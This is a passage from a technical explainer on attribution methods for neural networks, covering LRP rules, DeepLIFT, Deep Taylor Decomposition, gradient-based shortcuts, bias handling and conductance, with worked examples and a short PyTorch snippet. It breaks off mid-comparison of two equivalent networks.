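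In the running example without biases, h1 receives +2 from x1 and −1 from x2. Adding the positive change first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 2, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, for an average effect of 1.5. Adding the negative change first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output from 2 to 1, for an average effect of −0.5. Multiplying these averages by the weight of 3 gives 4.5 and −1.5. Adding the contribution of 2 that each input makes through h2 gives (6.5, 0.5).

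Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs themselves could be switched on gives the same scores. Averages over all such orders are called Shapley values, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe RevealCancel as an approximation to them. RevealCancel only approximates them because it groups inputs by sign and works on one nonlinearity at a time. For min(x1, x2), it gives each input half of the credit.

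"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested the rules on images of handwritten digits by using their scores to choose up to 20% of the pixels to erase, with the aim of turning one digit into another. RevealCancel worked best, and replacing it with Rescale made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was not a common problem in this network.

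A second test used simulated DNA sequences containing two known patterns. Rescale sometimes missed one pattern when the network was detecting both together, but using RevealCancel in every layer added noise. The best results came from RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues think that inactive units often receive only noise, which Rescale blocks and RevealCancel can pass on. The best rule depended on the layer, the network and the task, and they could identify it only because they knew where the patterns were.

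The choice of output also affects the scores. If a network applies a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, to the sum x1 + x2, then with a baseline of zeros, the input (50, 0) gives x1 a score of 0.5. The input (100, 100) gives it only 0.25, because x1 and x2 now share the output's maximum rise of 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the number that goes into the sigmoid instead of the one that comes out.

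### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Earlier researchers had chosen the LRP rules mainly by heuristics. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to give the rules a mathematical basis. Their method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, derives the rules from first-order Taylor expansions, one for each unit.

Each expansion needs a root point, a reference point where the output is zero, which is hard to find for a whole network. Montavon and colleagues therefore split the network into its simple functions, since a formula can directly give root points for a single ReLU unit. They expand each unit's relevance as a function of the layer below, pass the resulting terms down as relevance, and repeat.

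In the running example, the relevance of h1 is 3 · ReLU(x1 − x2), which reaches zero on the line x1 = x2. Each input's share is the derivative, 3 or −3, times its distance from the root point. Different root points on this line yield different rules:

| Root point for h1 | How to find it from (2, 1) | Shares of the relevance of 3 | Rule | Scores for the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Set all inputs to zero | 6 and −3 | Basic | (8, −1) |
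| (1, 1) | Lower only the inputs with positive weights | 3 and 0 | z+ | (5, 2) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | Take the nearest root point | 1.5 and 1.5 | w² | (2.3, 4.7) |

The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone and suits inputs that can take any value. For h2, its root point is (1.2, −0.6), which would not be allowed if inputs had to be non-negative. The z+ rule keeps the root point non-negative, so Montavon and colleagues use it above the first layer, where ReLUs have already removed negative values. The zB rule is meant for the first layer and keeps the root point within the permitted range of pixel values.

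The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but the user must now choose a root point instead of a rule. Montavon and colleagues narrow this choice by requiring scores to be conserved and never negative. The second requirement assumes that no pixel counts against the detected object. This is false in the running example, where removing x2 increases the output.

The expansion is also exact only in simple networks. The relevance of h1 is exactly 3 times its value, but in a deeper network that factor depends on the lower units. Montavon and colleagues treat it as a constant, arguing that it changes only weakly.

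A test of Deep Taylor Decomposition used images with two handwritten digits, where the network had to detect one and ignore the other. Expanding the whole network at its nearest root point lost a large fraction of the relevance, while Deep Taylor Decomposition preserved the total and highlighted the whole digit. The test covered conservation and appearance, but not whether changing the highlighted pixels changed the output as the scores predicted.

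### Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution

Some methods change the backward pass without trying to divide the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced Deconvnet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in an image had activated a hidden unit. They ran the network's operations in reverse and applied a ReLU to the backward signal, because the values they were trying to reconstruct could not be negative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* later showed that Deconvnet is nearly the same as computing a gradient, but handles ReLUs differently.

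Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two treatments in Guided Backpropagation:

| Method | When a ReLU lets the backward signal through | Result at (1, 2) | Result at (2, 1), with the weight 3 changed to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | Its forward input is positive | (1, 2) | (−2, 5) |
| Deconvnet | The backward signal is positive | (4, −1) | (1, 2) |
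| Guided Backpropagation | Both are positive | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

At (1, 2) the first hidden unit is off, but Deconvnet still passes a signal through it. When the weight is −3, Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal through h1, so the result no longer shows that increasing x1 would lower the output. Springenberg and colleagues deliberately removed such negative signals because this gave sharper pictures, and they state that the result is not a true gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that both methods can therefore miss inputs that lower the output.

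Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, argued that Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP fail even on a linear model. In their example, the inputs are x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. A model that recovers s must compute x1 − x2. If s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (3, 2), the output is 1, and the basic LRP rule gives (3, −2). The second input receives a score of −2 even though it contains no signal and the model uses it only to cancel the disturbance.

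Their method, PatternAttribution, learns from data how each input varies with a unit's output, using only cases where the unit is active. The backward pass then multiplies each weight by this learned value. In the example, the first input rises one-for-one with the signal and the second doesn't vary with it, so the scores are (1, 0). Learning these values for a large image network took three to four hours on four graphics processors, after which each explanation took no more computation than a gradient. Kindermans and colleagues tested several rules by replacing the highest-scoring patches of images with their average color, and the network's confidence fell fastest when the scores came from PatternAttribution.

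The linear example shows a difference of purpose more than an error in LRP. PatternAttribution finds where the signal is in the data, while (3, −2) describes how the model computes its output. The model does use x2, since setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3. PatternAttribution's scores also depend on the data used to learn the patterns, so the network and the form of the rule aren't enough to determine them.

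### Stability, hidden units and speed

Local rules can make scores more stable. In the running example, raising x2 from 1.99 to 2.01 while x1 stays at 2 switches off h1 but barely changes the output, from 6.01 to 6.02. The basic rule's scores jump from (8, −1.99) to (2, 4.02), and gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline jump in the same way. The z+ scores only move from (2.03, 3.98) to (2, 4.02). The γ rule also avoids the jump, because the signal through h1 fades as h1 approaches zero. Samek and colleagues compare this effect to that of SmoothGrad, which needs many backward passes instead of one.

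Samek and colleagues, several of whom developed LRP, also compared LRP with integrated gradients by removing the highest-scoring pixels from photographs. With integrated gradients, the output fell faster at first but then stalled. In one case, removing 10% of the pixels destroyed most of the score for a dog that still looked almost intact. With LRP, the output fell more steadily until the evidence for the object was gone. They take this as a sign that integrated gradients finds the most sensitive pixels but not the whole object. A test that rewards the fastest initial fall would favor integrated gradients.

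LRP was much faster in their comparison. On one image network, it produced 204 explanations per second against 5.8 for integrated gradients, mostly because they used 25 gradient evaluations for each integrated-gradients explanation. LRP took about three times as long as running the network forward, which is close to the time a single gradient usually takes.

LRP also scores the hidden units as it passes relevance back to the input, with no extra computation. Samek and colleagues suggest stopping at a hidden layer and adding up the relevance of units that represent the same concept. Conservation makes these sums easy to interpret, because the group totals add up to the output. But an ordinary backward pass computes derivatives for hidden units too. In the running example, multiplying these derivatives by the units' values gives 3 and 4, the same relevance that LRP assigns.

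## When one gradient call replaces the layer-by-layer procedure

Ancona and colleagues proved that this match between relevance and derivatives holds more generally. If ε is small enough to ignore, the ε rule always gives a unit its value times a derivative. This is the true derivative in a ReLU network and a modified one with other nonlinearities. In both cases, ordinary software can get the LRP scores from one call to its gradient routine.

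### The proof

As before, unit j adds up the contributions ai · wij and its bias to get zj. It then returns the value aj = f(zj). With ε left out, the ε rule gives a lower unit the relevance

Ri = Σ (ai · wij / zj) · Rj

where the sum runs over the units j above it. Now define a second quantity for each unit, the modified derivative m. It is 1 for the output, and for every lower unit it is

mi = Σ wij · (f(zj) / zj) · mj

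This is the chain rule, except that f(zj)/zj takes the place of the slope f′(zj).

The claim is that Ri = ai · mi for every unit. It holds at the output, where LRP starts with the output's own value and m is 1. Suppose it holds for all units in one layer. For a unit in the layer below, substitute aj · mj for Rj, and f(zj) for aj:

Ri = Σ (ai · wij / zj) · f(zj) · mj = ai · Σ wij · (f(zj) / zj) · mj = ai · mi

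The claim therefore also holds in the layer below and, by repeating the argument, in every layer down to the input, where the score of xi is xi · mi.

For a ReLU, f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when z is negative. The modified derivative therefore equals the true derivative, so the ε rule gives the same scores as gradient times input at any depth. This also holds for networks with biases, as long as the denominator includes them.

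Two papers had already proved the ReLU case. In *Not Just a Black Box*, an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied out two successive LRP steps and found that the values of the units in between cancel. They also pointed out that LRP has numerical problems when a unit's inputs nearly cancel, and that gradient times input avoids these problems because it never computes the large fractions that result.

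They stated the result for all piecewise-linear nonlinearities, which is too broad. The function f(z) = min(z, 1) is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0 while f(z)/z is 0.5. The result holds only if every linear piece lies on a line through the origin, as both pieces of a ReLU do.

In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016), Kindermans, Müller and colleagues gave a proof by induction that also covers max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest of a group of values. They treated each bias as the weight on an extra unit whose value is always 1. Near any given input, such a network computes a linear function, so they concluded that the basic rule correctly decomposes the network's computation there. The equivalence also means the rule shares the weaknesses of gradient times input. In their test on handwritten digits,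 its maps were crisp on clean images, partly because black pixels have the value zero, but got worse with added noise.

### DeepLIFT and other nonlinearities

The proof for DeepLIFT is very short, because its multipliers follow a chain rule and differ from the true derivatives only at the nonlinearities. In the table, z̄ is the value of z on the baseline input, and the numerical columns use z̄ = 0.

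| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | ReLU, z = 2 | tanh, z = 2 | Sigmoid, z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| LRP with the ε rule | f(z) / z | 1 | 0.48 | 5.25 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

LRP multiplies the resulting derivative by the input, and DeepLIFT multiplies it by the input's difference from the baseline. The two methods agree everywhere if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because z̄ and f(z̄) are then zero at every unit.

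The sigmoid column shows where the ε rule goes wrong. A sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so f(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is already about 50, while the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25.

Ancona and colleagues saw the effect in experiments published in 2017. They removed n random features from an input by setting them to zero, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those features' scores. For each n, they measured the correlation over 100 random sets and averaged it over a thousand inputs. They say a method satisfies "Sensitivity-n" if the change equals the sum for every set of n features. Completeness is the special case in which n is the total number of features.

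The networks classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. The digit networks came in versions with one of four nonlinearities. With ReLUs, the ε rule matched gradient times input, as it must. With sigmoids and softplus (a smoothed ReLU), which are both above zero at z = 0, the rule failed to produce meaningful scores and put most of the attribution on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspected that the unbounded factor caused this.

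DeepLIFT's results were very close to those of integrated gradients in most tests, but the two methods differed on a recurrent network for film reviews, where some units multiply two signals together. On Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, whichever factor they used.

The sigmoid failure matters less for current language models, whose usual nonlinearities satisfy f(0) = 0. For example, SiLU is f(z) = z · σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, so its factor f(z)/z is σ(z), which lies between 0 and 1.

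### Changing the backward pass with a stop-gradient

A program can replace the slope of a nonlinearity without touching its output. Write f(z) as a product,

f(z) = z · [f(z) / z]

and tell the software to treat the part in square brackets as a constant. This instruction is a stop-gradient, which PyTorch calls `detach`. The forward pass still returns f(z). In the backward pass, the derivative of z times a constant is the constant, so the software uses f(z)/z where it would have used f′(z).

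Here is the running example with SiLU in place of ReLU:

```python
import torch

W1 = torch.tensor([[1., -1.], [1., 2.]])
w2 = torch.tensor([3., 1.])

def silu_lrp(z):
    # same output as SiLU, but slope sigmoid(z)
    return z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()

x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True)
y = w2 @ silu_lrp(W1 @ x)        # 6.12
y.backward()
scores = x.detach() * x.grad     # 6.35, -0.23
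```

The only LRP-specific code is the call to `detach`. We can check the result by hand. The hidden values are 1 · σ(1) = 0.73 and 4 · σ(4) = 3.93. The output is 3 · 0.73 + 3.93 = 6.12, so LRP gives the hidden units relevance 2.19 and 3.93. The first unit receives contributions of 2 and −1 from the inputs, so it passes down 4.39 and −2.19. The second receives 2 and 2, so it passes down 1.96 to each input. The inputs' totals are 6.35 and −0.23, which add up to the output, 6.12.

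With an ordinary SiLU, the same program returns the true gradient, and gradient times input gives scores of 7.67 and −0.68. These sum to 6.99, which is 0.87 more than the output. The one-call version of LRP therefore computes different scores from gradient times input, not an approximation to them, and in this case its scores sum to the output.

The documentation page *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* for LXT, a library for applying LRP to transformers, derives the same factor for a SiLU block. LXT's version keeps the forward function unchanged and defines a custom backward function that multiplies by SiLU(z)/(z + ε). The sample code returns an undefined variable, so it needs a small correction before it will run. The page also explains why the starting values match. LRP starts with the output's value as relevance, and the first step divides by that value, giving the 1 that every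 gradient calculation starts with.

### The z+ and γ rules in one call

The ε rule is the easiest case because it leaves the weighted sums alone. The z+ rule changes how the sums divide relevance, but Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that one gradient call can handle it too. If p is the sum of a unit's positive contributions, rewrite its total z as

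z = p · [z / p]

and hold the bracket constant. The value is still z, but the gradient now flows only through the positive contributions. In the original ReLU example, the first hidden unit has p = 2 and z = 1, so the bracket is ½. The backward pass returns 3 · ½ · 1 + 1 = 2.5 for x1 and 0 + 2 = 2 for x2. Multiplying by the inputs gives (5, 2), the z+ scores from the layer-by-layer calculation.

The γ rule needs only a different p, the sum after multiplying the positive weights by 1 + γ.

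| Rule | Output | Gradient returned | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7 | (4, −1) | (8, −1) |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 7 | (3, 1) | (6, 1) |
| z+ | 7 | (2.5, 2) | (5, 2) |

The gradient call also works with a large ε. The proof above omits ε, but including it only changes the factor to f(z)/(z + ε) for positive z. With ε = 1, the scores are again (4.6, 0.1). Ancona and colleagues' five-line TensorFlow code keeps ε in the denominator this way.

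### Software and speed

Early LRP software computed relevance explicitly. Samek and colleagues describe one version that loops forward and backward over the layers, which suits networks that are a simple chain, and another that attaches extra functions to the layers to handle shortcut connections. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) breaks each LRP step into four operations: compute the weighted sums, divide the relevance by them, send the result back through the weights, and multiply by the units' values. It recommends using the layer's existing forward routine for the first operation and its gradient routine for the third. Much of the relevance pass was therefore already a gradient pass, with a division and a multiplication at every layer that mostly cancel.

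Arras and colleagues removed those steps in their toolbox LRPx, which changes only the nonlinear layers. They trace the technique to a 2023 paper by Eberle and colleagues and supply the proofs that earlier users had left out. They used AttnLRP, a variant of LRP for transformers, to compare the speed of LRPx with that of the LXT version available in February 2025, which overwrote the backward function of every layer. Across 1,000 sentences and two kinds of graphics processor, LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on the language model BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT's documentation now presents the one-call method and credits Arras and colleagues for it.

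Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, kept a separate relevance pass instead of replacing it with a gradient call. Their system, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. It reads the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, so the user doesn't have to modify the model. Across 15 networks for images, text and sound, the rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 recorded operations.

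Addition shows the extra work that a separate pass requires. To divide the relevance of a + b, DynamicLRP needs the values of a and b, which PyTorch doesn't store because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is always 1. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, searches further down the record for the missing values, and then completes the division. The one-call method needs no rule for addition.

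Lee and Millan Arias compared speed, memory and faithfulness on two image classifiers. To measure faithfulness, they deleted pixels in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and took the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better, and random relevance scores give an area of about zero.

| Network | Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory | Faithfulness |
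|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-b-16 | Gradient times input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB | −0.003 |
| ViT-b-16 | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB | 1.46 |
| ViT-b-16 | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB | 1.46 |
| VGG16 | Plain gradient | 156.83 | 0.89 GB | 0.73 |
| VGG16 | LRP in the Zennit toolbox | 29.41 | 1.4 GB | 1.69 |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB | 1.77 |

On ViT-b-16, a transformer, the true gradient was six times as fast as DynamicLRP but no better than chance. Lee and Millan Arias didn't test a one-call version of LRP, so we don't know how much of the speed gap it would close. DynamicLRP's main advantage is that it is easier to use with new architectures, because the one-call version requires someone to find and rewrite the nonlinear parts of each model.

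### What happens to the biases

The equivalence with gradient times input holds only if the bias is counted in the denominator. Some of the relevance then goes to the bias and never reaches the inputs. In the running example with a bias of −0.5 on the first hidden unit, that unit has a value of 0.5 and a relevance of 1.5. The contributions from x1, x2 and the bias are 2, −1 and −0.5, so they receive relevance of 6, −3 and −1.5. Each input also receives 2 through the second hidden unit, which brings the input scores to 8 and −1. These sum to 7, while the network's output is 5.5. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check the code, since the scores should then sum to the output.

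A programmer can instead leave the bias out of the denominator, as *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* does in its formula for the z+ rule. Each unit's whole score is then divided among its inputs. Under the basic rule, the first hidden unit passes down 3 and −1.5, and the final scores are (5, 0.5), which do sum to 5.5. But the factor is now f(z)/(z − b), which is no longer the slope of a ReLU and can become very large. If a unit gets 0.01 from its inputs and 5 from its bias, the inputs receive all 5.01, and the factor is 501.

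The third option is to score the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that for any ReLU network

F(x) = Σ xi · ∂F/∂xi + Σ bj · ∂F/∂bj

The proof is the same scaling argument as before. In a network with biases, doubling the inputs and all the biases doubles the output, but doubling the inputs alone doesn't. Euler's theorem therefore applies to the inputs and biases together, and one backward pass computes all the derivatives.

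| Treatment of the bias | x1 | x2 | Bias | Sum of reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its share | 8 | −1 | not reported | 7 |
| Left out of the shares | 5 | 0.5 | none | 5.5 |
| Scored separately | 8 | −1 | −1.5 | 5.5 |

The separate score of −1.5 is the relevance that disappeared into the bias under LRP.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that no set of input scores can both stay the same throughout a linear region and always determine the output when combined with the input. A linear function of n inputs has n slopes and a constant, and n scores can't represent all n + 1 numbers. Integrated gradients is complete, but in their example its scores change within a linear region. The output is x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The input ranked as more important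 changes, although the slopes at the two points are the same.

Biases can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a network using only its bias term still correctly classified more than 30% of test images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But a score for a bias is hard to use when the question is about the inputs. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the method gives the full score of 1 to the outer bias and nothing to x. These scores add up to the output, but they don't show that increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

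For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the input and bias scores into one map called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each layer's map and enlarge it to image size, so the combined map no longer sums to the output. Wang and colleagues note that the practical version also drops the biases of the fully connected layers. Sarpong and Commey point out that even the exact scores sum to the output itself, which differs from the change in output from the baseline whenever the network gives a nonzero output for a zero input.

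The same accounting works for curved nonlinearities. Near a given z, SiLU behaves like a line with slope f′(z) and intercept f(z) − f′(z) · z, which Srinivas and Fleuret call an implicit bias. In the SiLU example, the implicit biases contribute −0.59 through the first hidden unit and −0.28 through the second, which accounts for the 0.87 by which gradient times input overshot the output. FullGrad reports this remainder separately, while LRP avoids it by changing the slope.

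In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) started from FullGrad and reached the same rule as LRP. They wanted input and bias scores to sum to the output in transformers, and proved that holding σ(z) constant in SiLU achieves this for that layer. Their method changes only the backward pass and adds no computational overhead. Reaching the same factor from two different starting points is somewhat reassuring, though both approaches assume that completeness is desirable.

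### Deep Taylor Decomposition with fixed root points

Deep Taylor Decomposition looks further from the gradient than LRP does, since it picks a root point for every unit. Sixt and Landgraf proved that it also reduces to a form of gradient times input under certain conditions. The network must consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. Each root point must lie in the same linear region as the layer's actual input, and it must be locally constant, meaning that a small change in that input doesn't move it. Then

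R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇F(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where x̃ is the root point at the input, ∇F is the true gradient and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If the root point is zero and has no relevance of its own, what remains is gradient times input.

The proof works down through the layers. A unit's relevance is a derivative multiplied by a distance from the root point, and expanding it one layer further down means differentiating that product. The product rule gives one term containing a second derivative, which is zero within a linear region, and another containing the movement of the root point, which is zero by assumption. This leaves only the ordinary derivative, and multiplying these derivatives over all the layers gives ∇F.

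In the running example, the point (1, 0.5) lies in the same region as the input (2, 1), and the network returns 3.5 there. If both hidden units use it as a fixed root point, the difference terms are 4 · 1 = 4 and −1 · 0.5 = −0.5. They sum to 3.5, which is the rise in the output from the root point to the input. The root point now serves as a baseline, and the layers no longer affect the scores.

The best-known rules don't meet the conditions. The z+ rule's root point for the first hidden unit moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) when x2 is raised to 1.1. The basic rule's root point is fixed at zero, the corner where the linear regions meet, so it isn't strictly inside any of them. Sixt and Landgraf also tested a small random network on 1,000 inputs and found that every rule they tried put some root points in the wrong region. They show that the theory can justify any explanation when root points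 may move with the input.

### What still has to be chosen

Several papers say that a dedicated layer-by-layer computation is unnecessary, but most of them mean only the procedure, not the choice of rules for particular layers. Ancona and colleagues write that their formulation needs no custom layers or operations. They also caution that the ε rule counts as a gradient method only for certain nonlinearities, and they thought networks with multiplied signals would still need special code. Arras and colleagues have since shown how to handle those products with a stop-gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, likewise computes it in one backward pass with "small, local modifications". LXT lists three types of layer to modify in a language model (SiLU, attention and normalization), and someone still has to decide how to modify each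 one.

Under the conditions of Sixt and Landgraf's stronger theorem, the scores depend only on the output function and the root point, so the layers aren't needed to define them either. Nor are the layers needed to define the ε rule's scores in a ReLU network when ε is negligible and the denominator includes the biases. Those scores equal gradient times input, so two such networks that compute the same function get the same scores, except at kinks.

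With other nonlinearities, this no longer holds, even for one input and one unit. The function tanh(x) equals 2 · σ(2x) − 1, so a network can compute it with either a tanh unit or a sigmoid unit. At x = 2 both versions return 0.96, and gradient times input gives x a score of 0.14 in both. The ε rule gives x a score of 0.96 in the tanh version and 1.96 in the sigmoid version, where the bias gets −1. A single gradient call can compute either ε-rule score, but the output function doesn't determine which one is the contribution of x.

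## Why attributions computed per layer may not combine into the attribution of the whole

A backward pass multiplies slopes from one layer to the next, which the chain rule justifies when the slopes are derivatives at a single point. But DeepLIFT and LRP replace some of those derivatives with ratios over larger steps, and integrated gradients averages derivatives along a line. Sundararajan et al. and Ancona et al. both point out that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for such quantities. So scores that are correct for each layer can combine into incorrect scores for the whole network.

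Average slopes multiply correctly along a chain with one quantity at each step. If x rises by 2, which makes u rise by 6, which makes y rise by 3, the average slopes are 3 and ½, and their product, 1.5, is the average slope of y with respect to x. The inequality that Sundararajan and colleagues use to illustrate the failure has this form, so its two sides are equal. The failure requires at least two quantities that change together, and their worked example with two inputs, described below, does show it.

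### A product of two ReLUs

Ancona and colleagues mention a function that shows the problem clearly:

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)

The two ReLUs output a and b. At the input (3, 2), both equal 2, so the network's output is 4. At the baseline (0, 0), the network's output is 0.

On the straight line between these points, the inputs are 3α and 2α. The first ReLU stays off until α = 1/3. After that, the derivative for x1 is b = 2α and the derivative for x2 is a = 3α − 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives

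x1: 3 · ∫ 2α dα = 3 · 8/9 = 8/3

x2: 2 · ∫ (3α − 1) dα = 2 · 2/3 = 4/3

with both integrals running from 1/3 to 1.

We now apply integrated gradients to each layer separately. In the upper layer, a and b both go from 0 to 2 and play the same role in the product, so each gets a score of 2. In the lower layer, a depends only on x1 and b only on x2, so all of a's score goes to x1 and all of b's goes to x2, which gives combined scores of (2, 2). If a unit had several inputs, we would divide its score among them according to how much each contributed to the change in the unit.

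Both results sum to 4 because the shares at each unit add up to 1. Combining complete attributions therefore always gives another complete attribution, so checking the sum can't detect a difference between the combined scores and those computed for the whole function.

DeepLIFT does worse when Ancona and colleagues compute it with a modified gradient, because this changes the slopes of the ReLUs but leaves the product's derivatives as they are. The first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its factor is 2/3. The second ReLU's factor is 1. The product's derivatives with respect to a and b are both 2 at the input. The scores are therefore 3 · 2/3 · 2 = 4 and 2 · 1 · 2 = 4, which sum to 8, twice the output. Gradient times input gives twice the right total for a product of two quantities, as it did for x1 · x2. Halving the product's derivatives would fix the sum, but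 the scores would be (2, 2).

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the whole function | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients on each layer, then combined | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, computed with a modified gradient | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The scores (2, 2) are defensible. Neither input alone raises the output above zero, so averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could be switched on also gives (2, 2). But someone who computes integrated gradients layer by layer will get the wrong numbers if they want the integrated gradients of the whole network.

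### A straight path becomes a bent one

The combined layer attributions differ from the attribution of the whole network because the two calculations use different paths. As the input moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), the hidden values (a, b) first move from (0, 0) to (0, 2/3), because the first ReLU is still off, and then to (2, 2). The calculation for the upper layer used a straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) instead.

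Computing the scores along the bent path gives the original scores again. On the first stretch, b rises but a is zero, so the product doesn't change and both units score zero. On the second stretch, a rises by 2 while b averages 4/3, so a scores 8/3, and b rises by 4/3 while a averages 1, so b scores 4/3.

The exact score for x1 is 3 times the average product of two slopes along the line, that of F with respect to a and that of a with respect to x1. The slopes average 1 and 2/3, and multiplying these averages would give a score of 3 · 1 · 2/3 = 2. But the first ReLU is on only in the later part of the line, where b is larger, so the product averages 8/9 and the score is 3 · 8/9 = 8/3.

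If one of the two factors is constant, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. This is why DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave the same attributions in the running example with a bias, where the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units and so the upper slopes never change. Attributions computed per layer also combine exactly in a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero, because every slope stays the same along the line. Without the −1, both calculations in the product example give (3, 3). Even when these conditions fail, the error may be small. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was close to integrated gradients in most of their tests.

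A straight line through a hidden layer can also pass through values that no input produces. At x = 2, the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) have values 2 and 1. The straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) has its midpoint at (1, 0.5). No input produces that point, because the first unit is 1 only when x = 1, and the second unit is then 0.

A bent path can still give implementation-invariant scores. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a path through the inputs that follows a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs influence which others. The graph and the causal relationships determine this path, not the network. A straight line through a hidden layer does depend on the network, since an equivalent network may have different hidden units.

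### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced a way to score hidden units that avoids the problem. They define the conductance of a hidden unit y as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond(y) = Σ (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xi dα

The formula multiplies the two derivatives at each point on the line before averaging, so the ordinary chain rule applies. The conductances in any one hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the product example, the conductances are 8/3 for a and 4/3 for b.

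Each term in the sum belongs to one unit and one input, so the terms form a table. For the running example with a bias of −0.5 on the first hidden unit, the table is:

| | Through x1 | Through x2 | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| h2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Each row of the table sums to the score for one hidden unit, and each column sums to the score for one input. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) recommends keeping the whole table to show which inputs account for a hidden unit's contribution.

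Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance is the same as following the bent path. On a straight line, xi − xi′ is the rate at which xi changes with α. Multiplying it by ∂y/∂xi and adding up over the inputs gives the rate at which y changes with α, by the chain rule. The formula becomes

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα

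which is integrated gradients in the hidden layer, along the path that the hidden values actually take.

The proof also gives a simpler way to compute conductance. A program runs the network at evenly spaced points on the line. At each point it multiplies the output's derivative with respect to the hidden unit by the unit's change since the previous point, and it sums the products. The method Dhamdhere and colleagues used needed several extra gradient operations and scaled badly enough that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

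In that experiment, they scored the filters of the Inception image classifier, where a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places. When they removed filters in order of conductance, starting with the highest, the network's prediction changed after an average of 3.7 removals, out of 5,484 filters. With an earlier measure called internal influence, removing the ten highest-scoring filters changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images. Internal influence averages ∂F/∂y but ignores how much y changed, so it can get the sign wrong. If y falls from 0 to −1 and the output falls with it, internal influence gives y a score of +1 and conductance gives it −1.

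Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect of removing single filters, lower than the 0.92 for gradient times activation, the hidden-unit version of gradient times input. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test favors gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. In another test, they trained small classifiers on only the five filters that each method ranked highest. These classifiers were right 69% of the time with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation.

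### Two networks with the same output

The chain-rule failure also explains why DeepLIFT can give different scores to equivalent networks. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two:

Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

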